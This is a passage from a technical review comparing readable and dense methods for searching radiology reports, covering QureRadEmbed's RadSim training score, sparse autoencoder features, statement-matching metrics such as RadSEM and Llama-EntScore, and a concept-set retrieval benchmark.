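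Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials refuted it. Doctors can't fully explain their own judgements either, because they draw on years of experience that they can't put into words. Choosing a less accurate model because it is readable harms patients when it misses disease that a better one would catch. On this argument, hospitals should test each system on a specific task against the available alternatives and use it only for that task, whether or not anyone can explain it.

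*To explain or not to explain?*, an article on clinical decision support, sets out the claim that health professionals care more about using information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how the source produced it. Post hoc explanations may not help much either. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues say these explanations give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the black box works. Rudin also distrusts post hoc explanations but draws the opposite conclusion about black boxes, having never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete one.

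The accuracy-first argument is weaker for search than for diagnosis. A biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was right, but a search result can be judged only after someone has decided what counts as similar. By this argument, a hospital that has tested a search engine on finding the same disease has no grounds for using it to find disease in the same place. The aspirin example is also about biological causes, which medicine often doesn't know. A doctor who asks why a report came back usually wants to know which findings matched, which can be answered without a theory of disease. The argument does show that a concept-set search's readability can't make up for the relevant patients it misses.

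### RadSim, a readable score for training

*QureRadEmbed* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) presents a text model trained specifically on the details radiologists care about. The researchers all work at Qure.ai, which sells AI software for medical imaging, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

They started from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a general-purpose embedding model with about four billion parameters. They tested it on triplets of a description, a better match and a worse match, where guessing would be right half the time. The model picked the better match in 66.1% of triplets about laterality (left or right) and 52.1% of those about size, where it had to tell which of two lesions was closer in size to a third.

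To teach it these distinctions, Prabhu and colleagues devised a score called RadSim. A language model first reads each report and extracts the attributes of every finding, leaving blank whatever the radiologist didn't state. Ordinary code then compares two reports. For each attribute of each finding it assigns an agreement r, multiplies it by a fixed weight w, and takes the weighted average:

RadSim = Σ w r / Σ w + adjustments for related findings

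The weights are 2.5 for presence, 2.5 for size, 1.2 for severity, 1.0 for laterality, 1.0 for location, 0.8 for shape and 0.6 for certainty. If neither report states a size or a shape, the code leaves that attribute out. The total stays between −1 and 1.

In Prabhu and colleagues' example, two descriptions of the same finding agree only partly on laterality and severity. Full agreement would score 6.30, the sum of the weights for presence (2.5), severity (1.2), laterality (1.0), location (1.0) and certainty (0.6). Size and shape are not counted. The partial mismatches lower the score by 0.98, which gives 5.32/6.30, or about 0.84.

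Size has its own formula. For two lesions of sizes a and b, the agreement is

r = 1 − 2 |a − b| / max(a, b)

Nodules of 8 mm and 10 mm therefore score 0.6, nodules of 5 mm and 10 mm score 0, and nodules of 5 mm and 20 mm score −0.5. A set of codes cannot easily express these gradations. Unlike the set formula, RadSim also raises the score for related diseases, such as emphysema and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and can add 0.20 when two different findings affect the same organ system.

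Even so, RadSim has a lot in common with the set formula. In both, a neural network extracts the findings and readable arithmetic compares them, using weights that a radiologist could dispute. One might well give more weight to the side, for instance. If complete disagreement counts as −1, two descriptions that differ only in left versus right would score (6.30 − 2.00) / 6.30, or 0.68, which is high for a mistake that could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong lung.

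RadSim is less transparent than it looks because its code adds a pseudo-random amount, up to 0.06 in either direction, to every score. This can reverse the order of two nearly tied pairs. The amount depends only on the text, so rerunning the code gives the same result.

### Teaching the network to reproduce the ranking

A search with QureRadEmbed doesn't calculate RadSim. It compares embeddings by cosine similarity, and RadSim only supplies the order that those cosines should follow. Whenever RadSim scores one pair of reports above another, training adds a penalty term:

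exp[ 20 × (cosine of the lower-ranked pair − cosine of the higher-ranked pair) ]

If the higher-ranked pair has a cosine of 0.89 and the other has 0.88, the term is exp(−0.2), or 0.82. Widening the gap to 0.2 reduces the term to 0.02, and putting the pairs in the wrong order by 0.01 raises it to 1.22. As with CLIP, only the order matters, so training doesn't push a pair that scores 0.84 on RadSim toward a cosine of 0.84.

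Prabhu and colleagues trained the model in three stages. The first used about 1.1 million chest X-ray reports, 174,000 CT reports, and RadThought, a dataset they made by turning about 690,000 of the X-ray reports into logical statements of evidence and increasingly general descriptions. The second used short generated descriptions that differed in one of ten attributes, such as size, side, severity or certainty. Average accuracy on triplets of such descriptions rose from 65.6% after the first stage to 99.6% after the second.

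The model still had a serious fault that this figure didn't reflect. When side and a second attribute both varied, the second often had more effect on the model's output. Among pairs that varied in side and size, the average cosine was 0.117 higher for opposite-side pairs than for same-side pairs. Pairs that varied in severity or in the number of lesions showed the same reversal. The third stage therefore added 50,000 pairs in which two attributes changed together, with a heavy penalty for confusing left and right. When size varied, same-side pairs then had the higher average cosine, by 0.602, and the correlation between the model's ranking and the intended one rose from 0.501 to 0.976. But accuracy on an older test of size fell from 99.8% to 70.7%. Even with a readable target, the designers couldn't improve the model's handling of side without making it worse at one of the size tests.

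### From generated phrases to real reports

After the third stage, the model still ordered 99.6% of the generated triplets correctly. The test phrases came from the same generator as the training phrases, although no phrase appeared in both sets. On 650 triplets that the team wrote separately, the model chose the better match 96.5% of the time, so it had learned more than the generator's templates.

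Finding real reports was much harder. In the main retrieval test, the model received the Findings section of a report and had to rank the Impression from the same study first. The share of queries for which it succeeded is known as Recall@1:

| Test collection | Reports | Original model | QureRadEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-I (public chest X-ray reports) | 3,419 | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| X-ray reports from four outside institutions | 5,000 | 5.7% | 12.4% |
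| CT reports from four outside institutions | 5,000 | 31.4% | 42.9% |
| MR reports (no MR in training) | 5,000 | 47.5% | 54.9% |
| Ultrasound reports (no ultrasound in training) | 4,276 | 23.6% | 32.9% |

QureRadEmbed beat nine other embedding models on all of these collections. The gains on MR and ultrasound are good evidence that dense models can handle language outside their training material.

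The low scores on X-ray reports are partly due to the test. Hundreds of healthy patients may have an Impression with little more than "no acute disease", but only the one from the original study counts as correct. When Prabhu and colleagues removed duplicates and used a chest collection in which 80% of the reports were abnormal, QureRadEmbed's Recall@1 was 86.0%, compared with 72.8% for the original model. A test closer to everyday use had 17 short queries, each naming a finding. About 75% of QureRadEmbed's top ten results were correct, compared with 59% for the original model. None of QureRadEmbed's results stated that the finding was absent, compared with 17% of the original model's.

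But the test format doesn't explain everything. In another experiment, Prabhu and colleagues made two versions of a real report, one with a single error and one harmlessly paraphrased. A good similarity score should rate the paraphrase as closer to the original. When the error was a switch between left and right, QureRadEmbed rated the paraphrase as closer in only 9.7% of X-ray comparisons and 7.4% of CT comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

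This is probably because a paraphrase changes words throughout the report, which moves the whole embedding, while switching the side changes only one or two words. Comparing the reports sentence by sentence raised the figures to 45.2% and 63.0%. GREEN, a language model that reads both reports and lists the errors, reached 80.6% and 77.8%, though it takes far longer. The same weakness could easily affect search. A search for a left-sided pneumothorax might rank a report of a right-sided one above a correct report that is worded less like the query. On a small set of queries that specified a side, 12.7% of QureRadEmbed's top ten results were on the wrong side, compared with 3.6% for zembed-1, a rival embedding model.

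The gap between 99.6% on the generated test and the results on real reports matters for search. The generated test shows that the network can represent the difference between left and right when little else varies, but a search engine has to preserve that difference when the same embedding also represents twenty other statements in the report.

Comparisons with human judgement are also mixed. On one set of reports, Prabhu and colleagues checked how well each method's ranking agreed with the number of significant errors that radiologists had found. Training raised the embedding model's agreement from 0.207 to 0.336, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GREEN scored 0.445, and RadGraph F1, which measures the overlap between the entities and relations in two reports, scored 0.399. That result is encouraging for structured comparison, but on a second set RadGraph F1 scored only 0.043, against 0.122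 for QureRadEmbed. On a third benchmark, where people rated the similarity of sentences, the special training lowered agreement from 0.428 to 0.246, so training a model on the distinctions its designers chose can move it away from what other readers mean by "similar".

The stored embeddings were useful for other tasks too. With only 100 labelled X-ray reports, a simple classifier that used them to detect findings reached an average F1 of 0.481, compared with 0.412 for the original model's embeddings. With the full training set of 16,000 reports, the gap was smaller (0.861 against 0.841), so the stored embeddings would help most at a hospital with few labelled reports.

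### What a user can still check

A radiologist can read the rules used to train QureRadEmbed, but not the embeddings it produces. They can see that laterality has a weight of 1.0 and argue that it should be 2.0. To make that change, engineers would have to recalculate the training scores, retrain the network and embed the whole archive again, whereas in a concept-set system they would change one number. After retraining, they would also have to test whether the network's output reflected the new weight, since the results for switched sides show how far its output on real reports can differ from what the rules specify.

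A user can still check some things, most directly by changing "left" to "right" in a query and seeing whether the results change. This needs no access to the model, but it tests only one query at a time.

Prabhu and colleagues trained 11 small add-ons, each of which takes two stored embeddings and scores their agreement on a single attribute, such as side or size. On generated pairs, the add-ons separated matches from mismatches almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.994. A search screen could use them to warn that a result matches the query in size but is on the wrong side, though the team hasn't yet tested this. The overall cosine isn't computed from these scores, so they are a post hoc explanation of the ranking, like the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from an embedding.

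A third possibility is to calculate RadSim for the query and each result. The user would then see where the two reports agree and differ, provided the language model had extracted the attributes correctly. One could also search by RadSim directly, but the retrieval tests compared the model only with nine other embedding models, so they don't show whether compressing RadSim scores into an embedding makes the search better or worse. If RadSim is used only to check the results, the user can spot a bad match but won't see a good one that the embedding ranked too low to appear.

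## Designs that combine dense models with readable units

A search can use a trained neural network and still compare reports by units that people can read. One design converts each embedding into a short list of features that people can name, then ranks reports by those features. Another uses a language model to split each report into single statements, then matches the statements. Both designs compute the score from the readable units, whereas RadSim only guides training.

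### Sparse autoencoders

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network has to represent more features than an embedding has numbers, so it represents them as overlapping directions in the space. Each number then mixes many features, which would explain why single numbers have no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the features by converting the embedding into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero.

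Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, applied the method to medical search at Doctolib, a French health technology company. They took three existing text encoders and left them unchanged. The one they examined most closely, BGE, gives each text an embedding x of 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder turns x into a code z of 3,072 numbers, one per feature, and then tries to rebuild x from the code:

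u = W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc

z = TopK(u)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder, W_enc, is a table of weights that computes an activation for each feature. The two b terms are learned offsets, and b_pre starts out as a kind of average embedding. The top-k step keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest, and any negative ones, to zero. With k = 64, about 2% of the features stay active. The decoder, W_dec, holds a direction for each feature. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂.

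Training reduces a loss with two parts:

L = L_rec + λ L_NCE

L_rec is the squared distance between x̂ and x, averaged over passages and questions. Minimizing it alone would favor codes that preserve the embedding, but those codes might not be good for search. L_NCE is the loss from CLIP's matching task, applied to the sparse codes of questions and the passages that answer them. The constant λ sets the balance between the two losses.

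After training, the search compares sparse codes and no longer uses the original embeddings, so the features are the quantities that determine the ranking. If every code is scaled to length 1, the cosine similarity of a question q and a passage d is a plain sum over the features:

cos(q, d) = Σⱼ zⱼ(q) zⱼ(d)

No activation is negative, so a feature active in both texts adds to the score and a feature active in only one adds nothing. If two texts each had 64 active features of equal strength, their cosine would be the number of shared features divided by 64. The unweighted set formula of Nützel and colleagues gives the same result for two sets of 64 codes. The main difference is that SNOMED CT's editors wrote its vocabulary, while the autoencoder learns its features from data and somebody has to work out afterwards what they mean.

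### The price in retrieval quality

Bouchacourt and Brison trained on CURE, a collection of 2,000 clinical questions and 244,600 passages from biomedical articles. They also tested the codes on five collections they had not used in training. The scores below are for BGE and use NDCG@10, which rates the first ten results from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top.

| Test collection | Original embeddings | Sparse, k = 64 | Sparse, k = 256 | Dense, retrained |
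|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (used in training) | 53.06 | 57.07 | 60.50 | 61.87 |
| NFCorpus | 38.17 | 31.89 | 35.61 | 36.62 |
| MIRIAD | 77.24 | 68.75 | 73.85 | 75.05 |
| R2MED Bioinformatics | 27.04 | 22.50 | 28.10 | 27.21 |
| R2MED Biology | 12.72 | 8.30 | 10.06 | 8.37 |
| R2MED Medical Sciences | 27.78 | 22.72 | 29.05 | 27.33 |

The sparse codes beat the original embeddings on CURE, but the gain came from training on CURE's questions and answers rather than from sparsity. When Bouchacourt and Brison trained for reconstruction alone, the 64-feature code scored about 5 points below the original embeddings and the 256-feature code matched them. The last column shows the same kind of network with 1,024 active features, as many as the original embedding has numbers. This retrained dense network scored 1.4 points higher than the sparse code at k = 256 and 4.8 points higher than the one at k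 = 64.

On the five unseen collections, the 64-feature code scored 4.4 to 8.5 points lower than the original embeddings. The 256-feature code scored lower on three and about a point higher on the other two. With Google's Gemini embeddings, which were stronger at the start on all five, the 256-feature code scored lower than the originals on every collection. Sparsity did sometimes reduce the loss from retraining. On Medical Sciences, for example, retraining the dense Gemini network lowered the score from 52.51 to 38.67, while the 256-feature code scored 47.86.

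These collections pair questions with articles and web pages, not one patient's report with another's, so the size of the trade-off could be quite different in a radiology archive.

### Naming the features

To name a feature, Bouchacourt and Brison gave a small medical language model, MedGemma 4B, the five passages and five questions that activated the feature most, plus two passages that didn't activate it. The model wrote a topic, a short description and some keywords. In a separate run, they gave the same model the description and a new text, and it estimated how likely the feature was to be active on that text.

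If the descriptions were accurate, these estimates would track the real activations. The correlation between the two was 0.44 on CURE and 0.23 to 0.33 on the other collections, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the individual numbers of the original BGE embeddings were described in the same way, the correlation was only 0.21 on CURE and 0.05 to 0.20 elsewhere. The features are therefore more readable than the numbers they replace, and part of their meaning carries over to new material. But the AUROC was only 0.74 on CURE and at most 0.68 elsewhere, so the descriptions often predict poorly when their features are active.

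The test also favoured strong features, because it counted a feature as active only if it was among a text's 20 strongest. In a further analysis of all 64, the model's average estimate on CURE was 0.46 for the five strongest features, 0.13 for the weakest group and 0.06 for inactive features. Readers can therefore learn little from the descriptions of the weakest features in a code.

Five clinicians who work with Doctolib got much better results. Each read 30 feature descriptions, each paired with a passage, and rated on a four-point scale whether the feature would be active. Their averaged ratings classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, and in the other three they judged an active feature to be inactive. However, Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 that scored best in the automated test, out of roughly 2,400. The clinicians could evidently use the best 2.5% of the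 descriptions, but a search screen would have to show any feature that matched, even if its description was poor.

The readability results for BGE also come from the 64-feature code, which had the lowest retrieval scores. Readability may well get worse as k rises. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a general web-search model and gave GPT-4.1 mini ten passages, nine of which strongly activated the same feature. GPT-4.1 mini identified the odd one out 86% of the time with 32 active features and 76% with 128. Over the same range, the reconstructed embeddings' search score on the main test rose from 80% to 90% of the original model's. Bouchacourt and Brison's Gemini code, with 128 active features, had a slightly higher correlation on CURE (0.49) than the 64-feature BGE code, so the choice of encoder matters too.

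Park and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a search user needs. They showed people a query and two passages, with the active features of each, and asked which passage the model had ranked higher. People answered correctly more than 90% of the time. However, the main results include no group that saw the passages without the features, and people can often guess the ranking by judging which passage fits the query better.

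### Why the wrong passage won

One CURE question is what laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking oral retinoids (drugs related to vitamin A), and how often. The 64-feature search ranked fourth a passage about acne patients that discusses laboratory monitoring of a retinoid at length but never mentions children. CURE labels that passage not relevant. A passage about newborns with a severe inherited skin disease came 23rd, although it contains the answer, which is to check blood lipids and liver function at the start, after one month, and every three months after that.

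Bouchacourt and Brison list the four features that most separate the two passages. Multiplying each feature's activation in the question by its activation in a passage gives its contribution to the cosine:

| Feature | Activation in the question | Contribution, acne passage | Contribution, newborn passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.183 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Retinoids | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.099 |
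| Surveillance | 0.220 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Infant health | 0.400 | 0 | 0.044 |
| Total of the four | | 0.256 | 0.143 |

The newborn passage names the tests without using the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", and both related features are zero. The "infant health" feature is as strong as "retinoids" in the question but weak in the newborn passage, which is mostly about survival. A developer can see from these features, but not from the two cosines alone, that the search raised scores for repeated words and gave too little weight to matching the right patients.

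The four features make up 53% of the acne passage's cosine and only 35% of the newborn passage's. Working backwards, the full cosines must be about 0.48 and 0.41. The remaining features therefore contributed about 0.23 to the acne passage and 0.27 to the newborn passage, which was the correct answer. The short list overstates the acne passage's lead, and a user who saw only those four rows wouldn't know that the other features together favoured the newborn passage.

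The descriptions can also mislead. In another example, the question is how kidney stones affect quality of life, and the top result is a relevant passage. One feature they share is named "pandemic impact", though neither text mentions a pandemic. The feature probably responds to questions about the impact of something, and the passages given to MedGemma happened to be about the pandemic. It adds only about 4% of the cosine here, but a doctor who saw it listed as a reason for the match would have good grounds to distrust the rest of the list.

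### Sparse features for images

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to about 910,000 CT and MRI slices. They reduced each image to its most active features and searched by comparing those features. With five features per image, the search kept 97.7% of dense retrieval quality for BiomedParse, a medical image model, and 92.8% for DINOv3, a general image model.

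These percentages overstate retrieval quality, because Wesp and colleagues measured it as the cosine similarity between the query and the retrieved images in the original dense space. A high score means that the fingerprints retrieve images the dense model also places close to the query. It doesn't measure whether a radiologist would find them similar, and a search that corrected one of the dense model's mistakes would score lower. The scores also fall in a narrow range, since a fingerprint with a single feature already scored 0.93 for BiomedParse, against 0.98 for the full embedding.

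As a control in the same study, the team also trained autoencoders on a BiomedParse network with random weights, which had learned nothing about anatomy. Some of them reconstructed its embeddings almost as well as the autoencoders for the trained network, but classifiers that used their codes to recognise anatomy did only slightly better than chance. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful.

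A language model named the features, and a separate run of the same model picked the right name out of five for 83 of the 100 most consistent DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 most consistent BiomedParse features. No clinicians took part. The images contained no disease, so the study doesn't show whether such features can distinguish a pneumothorax from a healthy lung.

In text search, a feature called "kidney stones" can be active because a text discusses kidney stones, whether or not the patient has any. That may be good enough for finding articles. But nearly a quarter of the observations in radiology reports state that a finding is absent, so searching them requires features that separate "pneumothorax" from "no pneumothorax". None of these experiments tested for that.

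### Comparing statements

Language models can deal with negation more directly by comparing what two reports assert. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a score of this kind for grading computer-written reports against a radiologist's. A search engine could compare a query with a past report in the same way, although the score wasn't designed for search.

GPT-5 first rewrites the Findings section of each report as a list of short sentences, each with one body site and one finding. "Patchy shadows in both lung fields" becomes one sentence about the left lung and another about the right. This keeps every modifier attached to its finding, which a flat set of codes doesn't do. For example, one report might describe a right effusion and a left pneumothorax, and another a left effusion and a right pneumothorax. If each word gets its own code, both reports become {right, left, effusion,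 pneumothorax} and the set formula gives them a perfect score, even though their sentence lists would have no sentence in common. Nützel and colleagues reduce the problem by looking up each phrase in context, but that works only if SNOMED CT has a code for the combination.

GPT-5 then pairs sentences from the two reports that have the same meaning, or where one is a more specific version of the other. It must not pair sentences that couldn't both be true of the same patient at the same time, however similar their wording, so "effusion" and "no effusion" get no credit for the word they share.

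Ordinary code calculates the score. A full match has a weight of 1. The code multiplies this by 1/3 for each respect in which one sentence is broader than the other, such as "left lung" against "left upper lobe". It multiplies by 0.75 if the sentences share only some details, such as size or severity, and by 0.5 if they share none. If M is the total weight of the matches and U the number of unmatched sentences in both reports, then

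F1 = 2M / (2M + U)

The code works this out separately for abnormal and normal findings and combines the results with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

In Yang and colleagues' worked example, the original chest X-ray report lists mild scoliosis and a prominent aortic knob (the part of the aorta that shows at the top of the heart's outline). The test version lists both as absent but otherwise matches the original. Four abnormal findings match and two don't, for an F1 of 8/10, or 0.80. Fifteen normal findings match, and the two findings wrongly listed as absent have no match, for an F1 of 30/32, or 0.94. With weights of 0.9 for abnormal findings and 0.1 for normal ones, the total is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.94, or 0.814, and a reader can trace every lost point to a particular sentence.

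If the test version had left out the scoliosis and the aortic knob instead of denying them, the normal findings would have scored 1 and the total would have been 0.820. Denying these two real abnormalities lowers the score by only 0.006 more than omitting them, so a search engine would probably need an extra penalty, like the contradiction term in the set formula.

Differences in detail can also have little effect on the score. When every sentence is paired, the metric applies a small deduction instead of using the F1. Two reports that agree on two abnormal findings but share no details about either would score 0.91. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too lenient when the clinical question depends on fine detail.

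The test of the ban on contradictions used 599 reports or excerpts, each with one rewrite that kept the meaning and one that reversed it. RadSEM scored the faithful rewrite higher in 597 cases and GREEN did so in 587. RaTEScore, which extracts medical entities and compares them by embedding, did so in only 374 (62%), while guessing would be right about half the time. Readable units are evidently not enough if the matching step treats opposites as similar.

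In a harder test, the team made five versions of each of 2,448 reports, from a harmless paraphrase to one with every finding reversed. RadSEM put all five in the right order for 81.9% of the reports, compared with 22.4% for RaTEScore and 5.3% for GREEN. But the test suits RadSEM unusually well, because the team made the changes to the same kind of short sentences that RadSEM uses, and GPT-5 both wrote the altered reports and did RadSEM's matching. Radiologists also haven't systematically checked the intermediate steps, so it isn't known how often GPT-5 drops a finding or pairs the wrong sentences.

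### Checking entities in context

Pearson, Adnan and Abdallah (2025), in *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER*, kept the entities and used a language model only to check their context. Their method, Llama-EntScore, compares a junior radiologist's draft with the final version that a senior colleague has corrected. A program extracts the medical terms from both reports. For each term they share, Llama 3.1 answers one question: do the two reports use it in the same context or a different one? A change in negation, severity or location should count as different. The score is

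matched / (matched + 2 × missing + 1.5 × mismatched + 1 × surplus)

where missing terms appear only in the final report and surplus terms only in the draft. This is the Tversky index with unequal weights, plus a term for shared words that mean different things. A draft with eight matched terms, one mismatched and one missing would score 8 / (8 + 1.5 + 2), or about 0.70.

On 115 pairs of reports from the UK and Qatar, Llama-EntScore's scores matched radiologists' scores exactly in 67% of cases, after rounding to whole numbers. Comparing entities alone reached 55%, simple word overlap 57%, and Llama without the entities 43%. Llama on its own scored similarity far too high. When the team changed a single negation in a report, it still rated the two versions 8.7 out of 10, compared with 9.7 for identical reports.

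The combination probably helps, but how much is uncertain. Its ten-percentage-point lead over word overlap amounts to about a dozen pairs, and Pearson and colleagues chose the weights partly by checking them against the radiologists' scores. They don't mention setting any pairs aside for a final test.

Llama-EntScore explains each score with a colour-coded list of matched, mismatched, missing and surplus terms, and with a paragraph that Llama writes after being given the score and asked for a reason. The list is more trustworthy because its terms are exactly what the formula counts. In the paragraph from the published example, the reasons given for a score of 0.63 are differences described as minor, which hardly account for the loss of more than a third of the points.

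Neither team tested its score on retrieval. RadSEM's rewriting step could run once for each report in an archive, but its matching step has to run a language model on every pair of reports. Llama-EntScore took 90 seconds per pair on an older graphics card. For now, either method could only re-rank a short list from a faster search.

### Concepts in training and in report writing

Some hybrid systems use medical concepts without making the search itself readable. *OC-Distill* (Liang, Jo and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on the vital signs of intensive-care patients to predict death in hospital and length of stay. Ordinary contrastive training pushes all patients apart equally, which causes the same problem as the false mismatches between healthy patients in CXR-BERT's training. *OC-Distill* reduced the push between patients whose diagnoses are related in the hierarchy of the International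 Classification of Diseases (ICD).

The similarity of two diagnoses is the fraction of the path from the top of the hierarchy that they share, and the similarity s of two patients is the average of the best matches across their diagnoses. The push then has a weight of (1 − s)⁵, so a pair with a similarity of 0.5 has only 3% of the usual weight. Exact code matching gave nearly half of all patient pairs a similarity of zero, because kidney stones and stones in the ureter, for example, have different codes. The hierarchy gives credit for related diseases, which the set formula does not, and fewer than 4% of pairs had a similarity of zero when it was used.

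The method helped most when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labels, a simple classifier on top of the network predicted death with an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.635 after ordinary contrastive training. When Liang and colleagues retrained the whole network with all the labels, the method's AUROC was 0.789, against 0.781 for ordinary contrastive training. The resulting embedding is as unreadable as any other, and it carries over errors in hospital coding, including diagnoses that hospitals exaggerate for billing.

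CEMRAG, which Salmè, Siciliano and colleagues published in 2026, uses concepts to help a language model write chest X-ray reports. It breaks an image's embedding into a weighted mix of 200 common two-word phrases from past reports and gives the language model the top five as keywords. It also supplies the reports of three similar cases and asks the model to favour sentences from those reports that contain the keywords. After fine-tuning, adding the keywords to plain retrieval raised the F1 score for 14 standard findings from 0.477 to 0.488.

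CEMRAG still finds the three similar past cases by comparing dense image embeddings, and the five keywords play no part in choosing them. A radiologist who saw the keywords beside the cases might reasonably assume that the cases were matched on those keywords.

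## Which method finds the right cases

The most direct evidence comes from Nützel and colleagues, who ran their concept-set search and several embedding models over the same chest X-ray reports. They used each method's results to build a training set for an image classifier, then measured how well that classifier recognised disease, without asking anyone to judge the search results themselves.

### One comparison on the same reports

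Nützel and colleagues started from a balanced set of 706 X-rays and their reports. They took ten reports for each of eight labels as queries and added the rest to a larger pool. They then used each search method to rebuild a training set from this pool, using one query per disease in turn. If the rebuilt set was about as large as the original, each of the 80 queries contributed eight or nine images. They trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, on the X-rays attached to the retrieved reports, tested it on 887 X-rays whose labels radiologists had verified, and averaged the AUROC over six runs.

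| Label | Concept sets | CXR-BERT | CLIP | Path distance | Balanced reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.819 | 0.849 |
| Atelectasis | 0.754 | 0.713 | 0.691 | 0.519 | 0.772 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.716 | 0.648 | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.784 |
| Consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material) | 0.657 | 0.590 | 0.570 | 0.591 | 0.776 |
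| Edema | 0.830 | 0.791 | 0.774 | 0.645 | 0.862 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.750 | 0.510 | 0.826 |
| Pneumonia | 0.665 | 0.620 | 0.656 | 0.555 | 0.739 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.701 | 0.726 | 0.696 | 0.537 | 0.831 |
| Mean | 0.741 | 0.711 | 0.702 | 0.613 | 0.805 |

Concept sets had the highest mean of any search method, about a third of the way from CXR-BERT's mean to that of the balanced reference set. The version using the Dice coefficient, which Nützel and colleagues mislabel as Jaccard, scored 0.739, so the choice of set formula hardly mattered. Bio-ClinicalBERT, an older clinical text model, scored 0.687.

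The means for concept sets and CXR-BERT had standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.006, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.030. But Nützel and colleagues don't say whether they drew new queries for each run. If they used the same 80 queries in all six runs, the standard deviations reflect only variation in the classifier's training, and another 80 queries might have produced a different result.

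The paper's text doesn't match its table. According to the text, concept sets beat CXR-BERT on five of the eight labels, CLIP on seven, and the other methods on all eight. In the table, they beat CXR-BERT on six labels and CLIP on all eight, but lose to path distance on cardiomegaly. Some of the wins are small. Concept sets lead CXR-BERT on pleural effusion by 0.010, with standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.015, so the difference may be noise. CXR-BERT's lead of 0.025 on pneumothorax may be noise too.

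### What the classifier's score leaves open

A classifier's AUROC is an indirect measure of search quality. Ten correct but nearly identical cases would give the classifier little to learn from, and a more varied set with a few wrong cases might train it better. A wrong result adds a mislabelled image to the training set if retrieved X-rays take the label of the query, but it only upsets the balance between diseases if they keep their original labels. Nützel and colleagues don't specify which labels they used or report what share of the retrieved reports had the disease in the query. The experiment is good evidence for collecting training images, but weaker evidence for a radiologist who will read five results or a researcher who needs every matching patient.

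Nützel and colleagues present the method as especially strong for rare diseases, but they tested only the eight most frequent labels because the others were too scarce for a reliable evaluation. Starting from ten examples per disease imitates a shortage of queries, but the archive still contains plenty of matching reports for conditions such as edema and pleural effusion. Concept sets might do better on a truly rare disease, because one specific code can pick out a single report among 200,000, but they might do worse if the disease's name seldom appeared in the extraction model's training data.

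The paper also doesn't list the preference weights used in this test. If Nützel and colleagues set the weight of anatomy to zero, they gave their method information about the task that the embedding models never received. In that case, fine-tuning an embedding model for disease detection might remove part of the lead.

The three embedding models were also between three and six years old by 2025. More recent radiology models, such as QureRadEmbed and the encoder in *RadEval*, found clearly more relevant reports than the general-purpose models they started from. Nobody has tested either one in this experiment, so the concept sets' lead of 0.030 over CXR-BERT doesn't show whether they would beat current embeddings.

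### Relabelling the archive

Nützel and colleagues also trained the classifier on labels derived with their codes. Its mean AUROC was 0.802, compared with 0.805 for the ordinary CheXpert labels. They report better results for pleural effusion and pneumothorax, but their table shows a tie at 0.826 for pleural effusion and a difference of 0.001 for pneumothorax, with standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.014. The new labels also depend on the CheXpert labels, because the program can keep those or merge them with its own. Training on labels from the codes alone, which the table apparently lists as "without retrieval", gave an AUROC of only 0.782.

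Labels from three language models did worse, with means between 0.739 and 0.756. Most of the shortfall comes from pleural effusion, where all three scored between 0.55 and 0.58, barely above chance. On pneumothorax, they all scored above 0.80. Such a low score on one common finding looks more like a fault in the prompt or in the matching of label names than a general weakness of language models. Over the other seven labels, Llama 3.3 averages 0.782 and the labels from the codes alone average 0.776. The relabelling experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that concept codes produce better labels than the alternatives.

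### When labels decide what counts as a match

Most other experiments on clinical search use automatic labels to decide which results are correct. *CheXtriev* (2026) describes a search for similar chest X-rays that represents each image by its anatomical regions. Its evaluation used nine findings and counted an X-ray as positive for a finding if any region was positive. Left and right effusions therefore counted as the same finding, even though the system represents the two sides separately.

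Wei, Kurtz and Cloppet (2025), in *A Semantically-Aware Relevance Measure for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval Evaluation*, object to scoring by single labels. They argue that precision and recall suit classification, where every item belongs to one of a few fixed classes, but that people search for all kinds of things, and a result can be somewhat relevant. They propose grading relevance by the UMLS codes in the two images' captions, with partial credit for related codes:

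relevance(A, B) = ( |A ∩ B| + λ |rel(A, B)| ) / |A ∪ B|

Here rel(A, B) is the set of codes that have no exact match in the other caption but are one link away from one of its codes, and λ is 0.5. For example, "veins" and "blood vessels" are one link apart. Captions with the codes {veins, thrombosis} and {blood vessels, thrombosis} have a Jaccard index of 1/3 and a graded score of (1 + 0.5 × 2)/3, or 2/3. The graded score gives partial credit for related concepts, which the formula of Nützel and colleagues does not.

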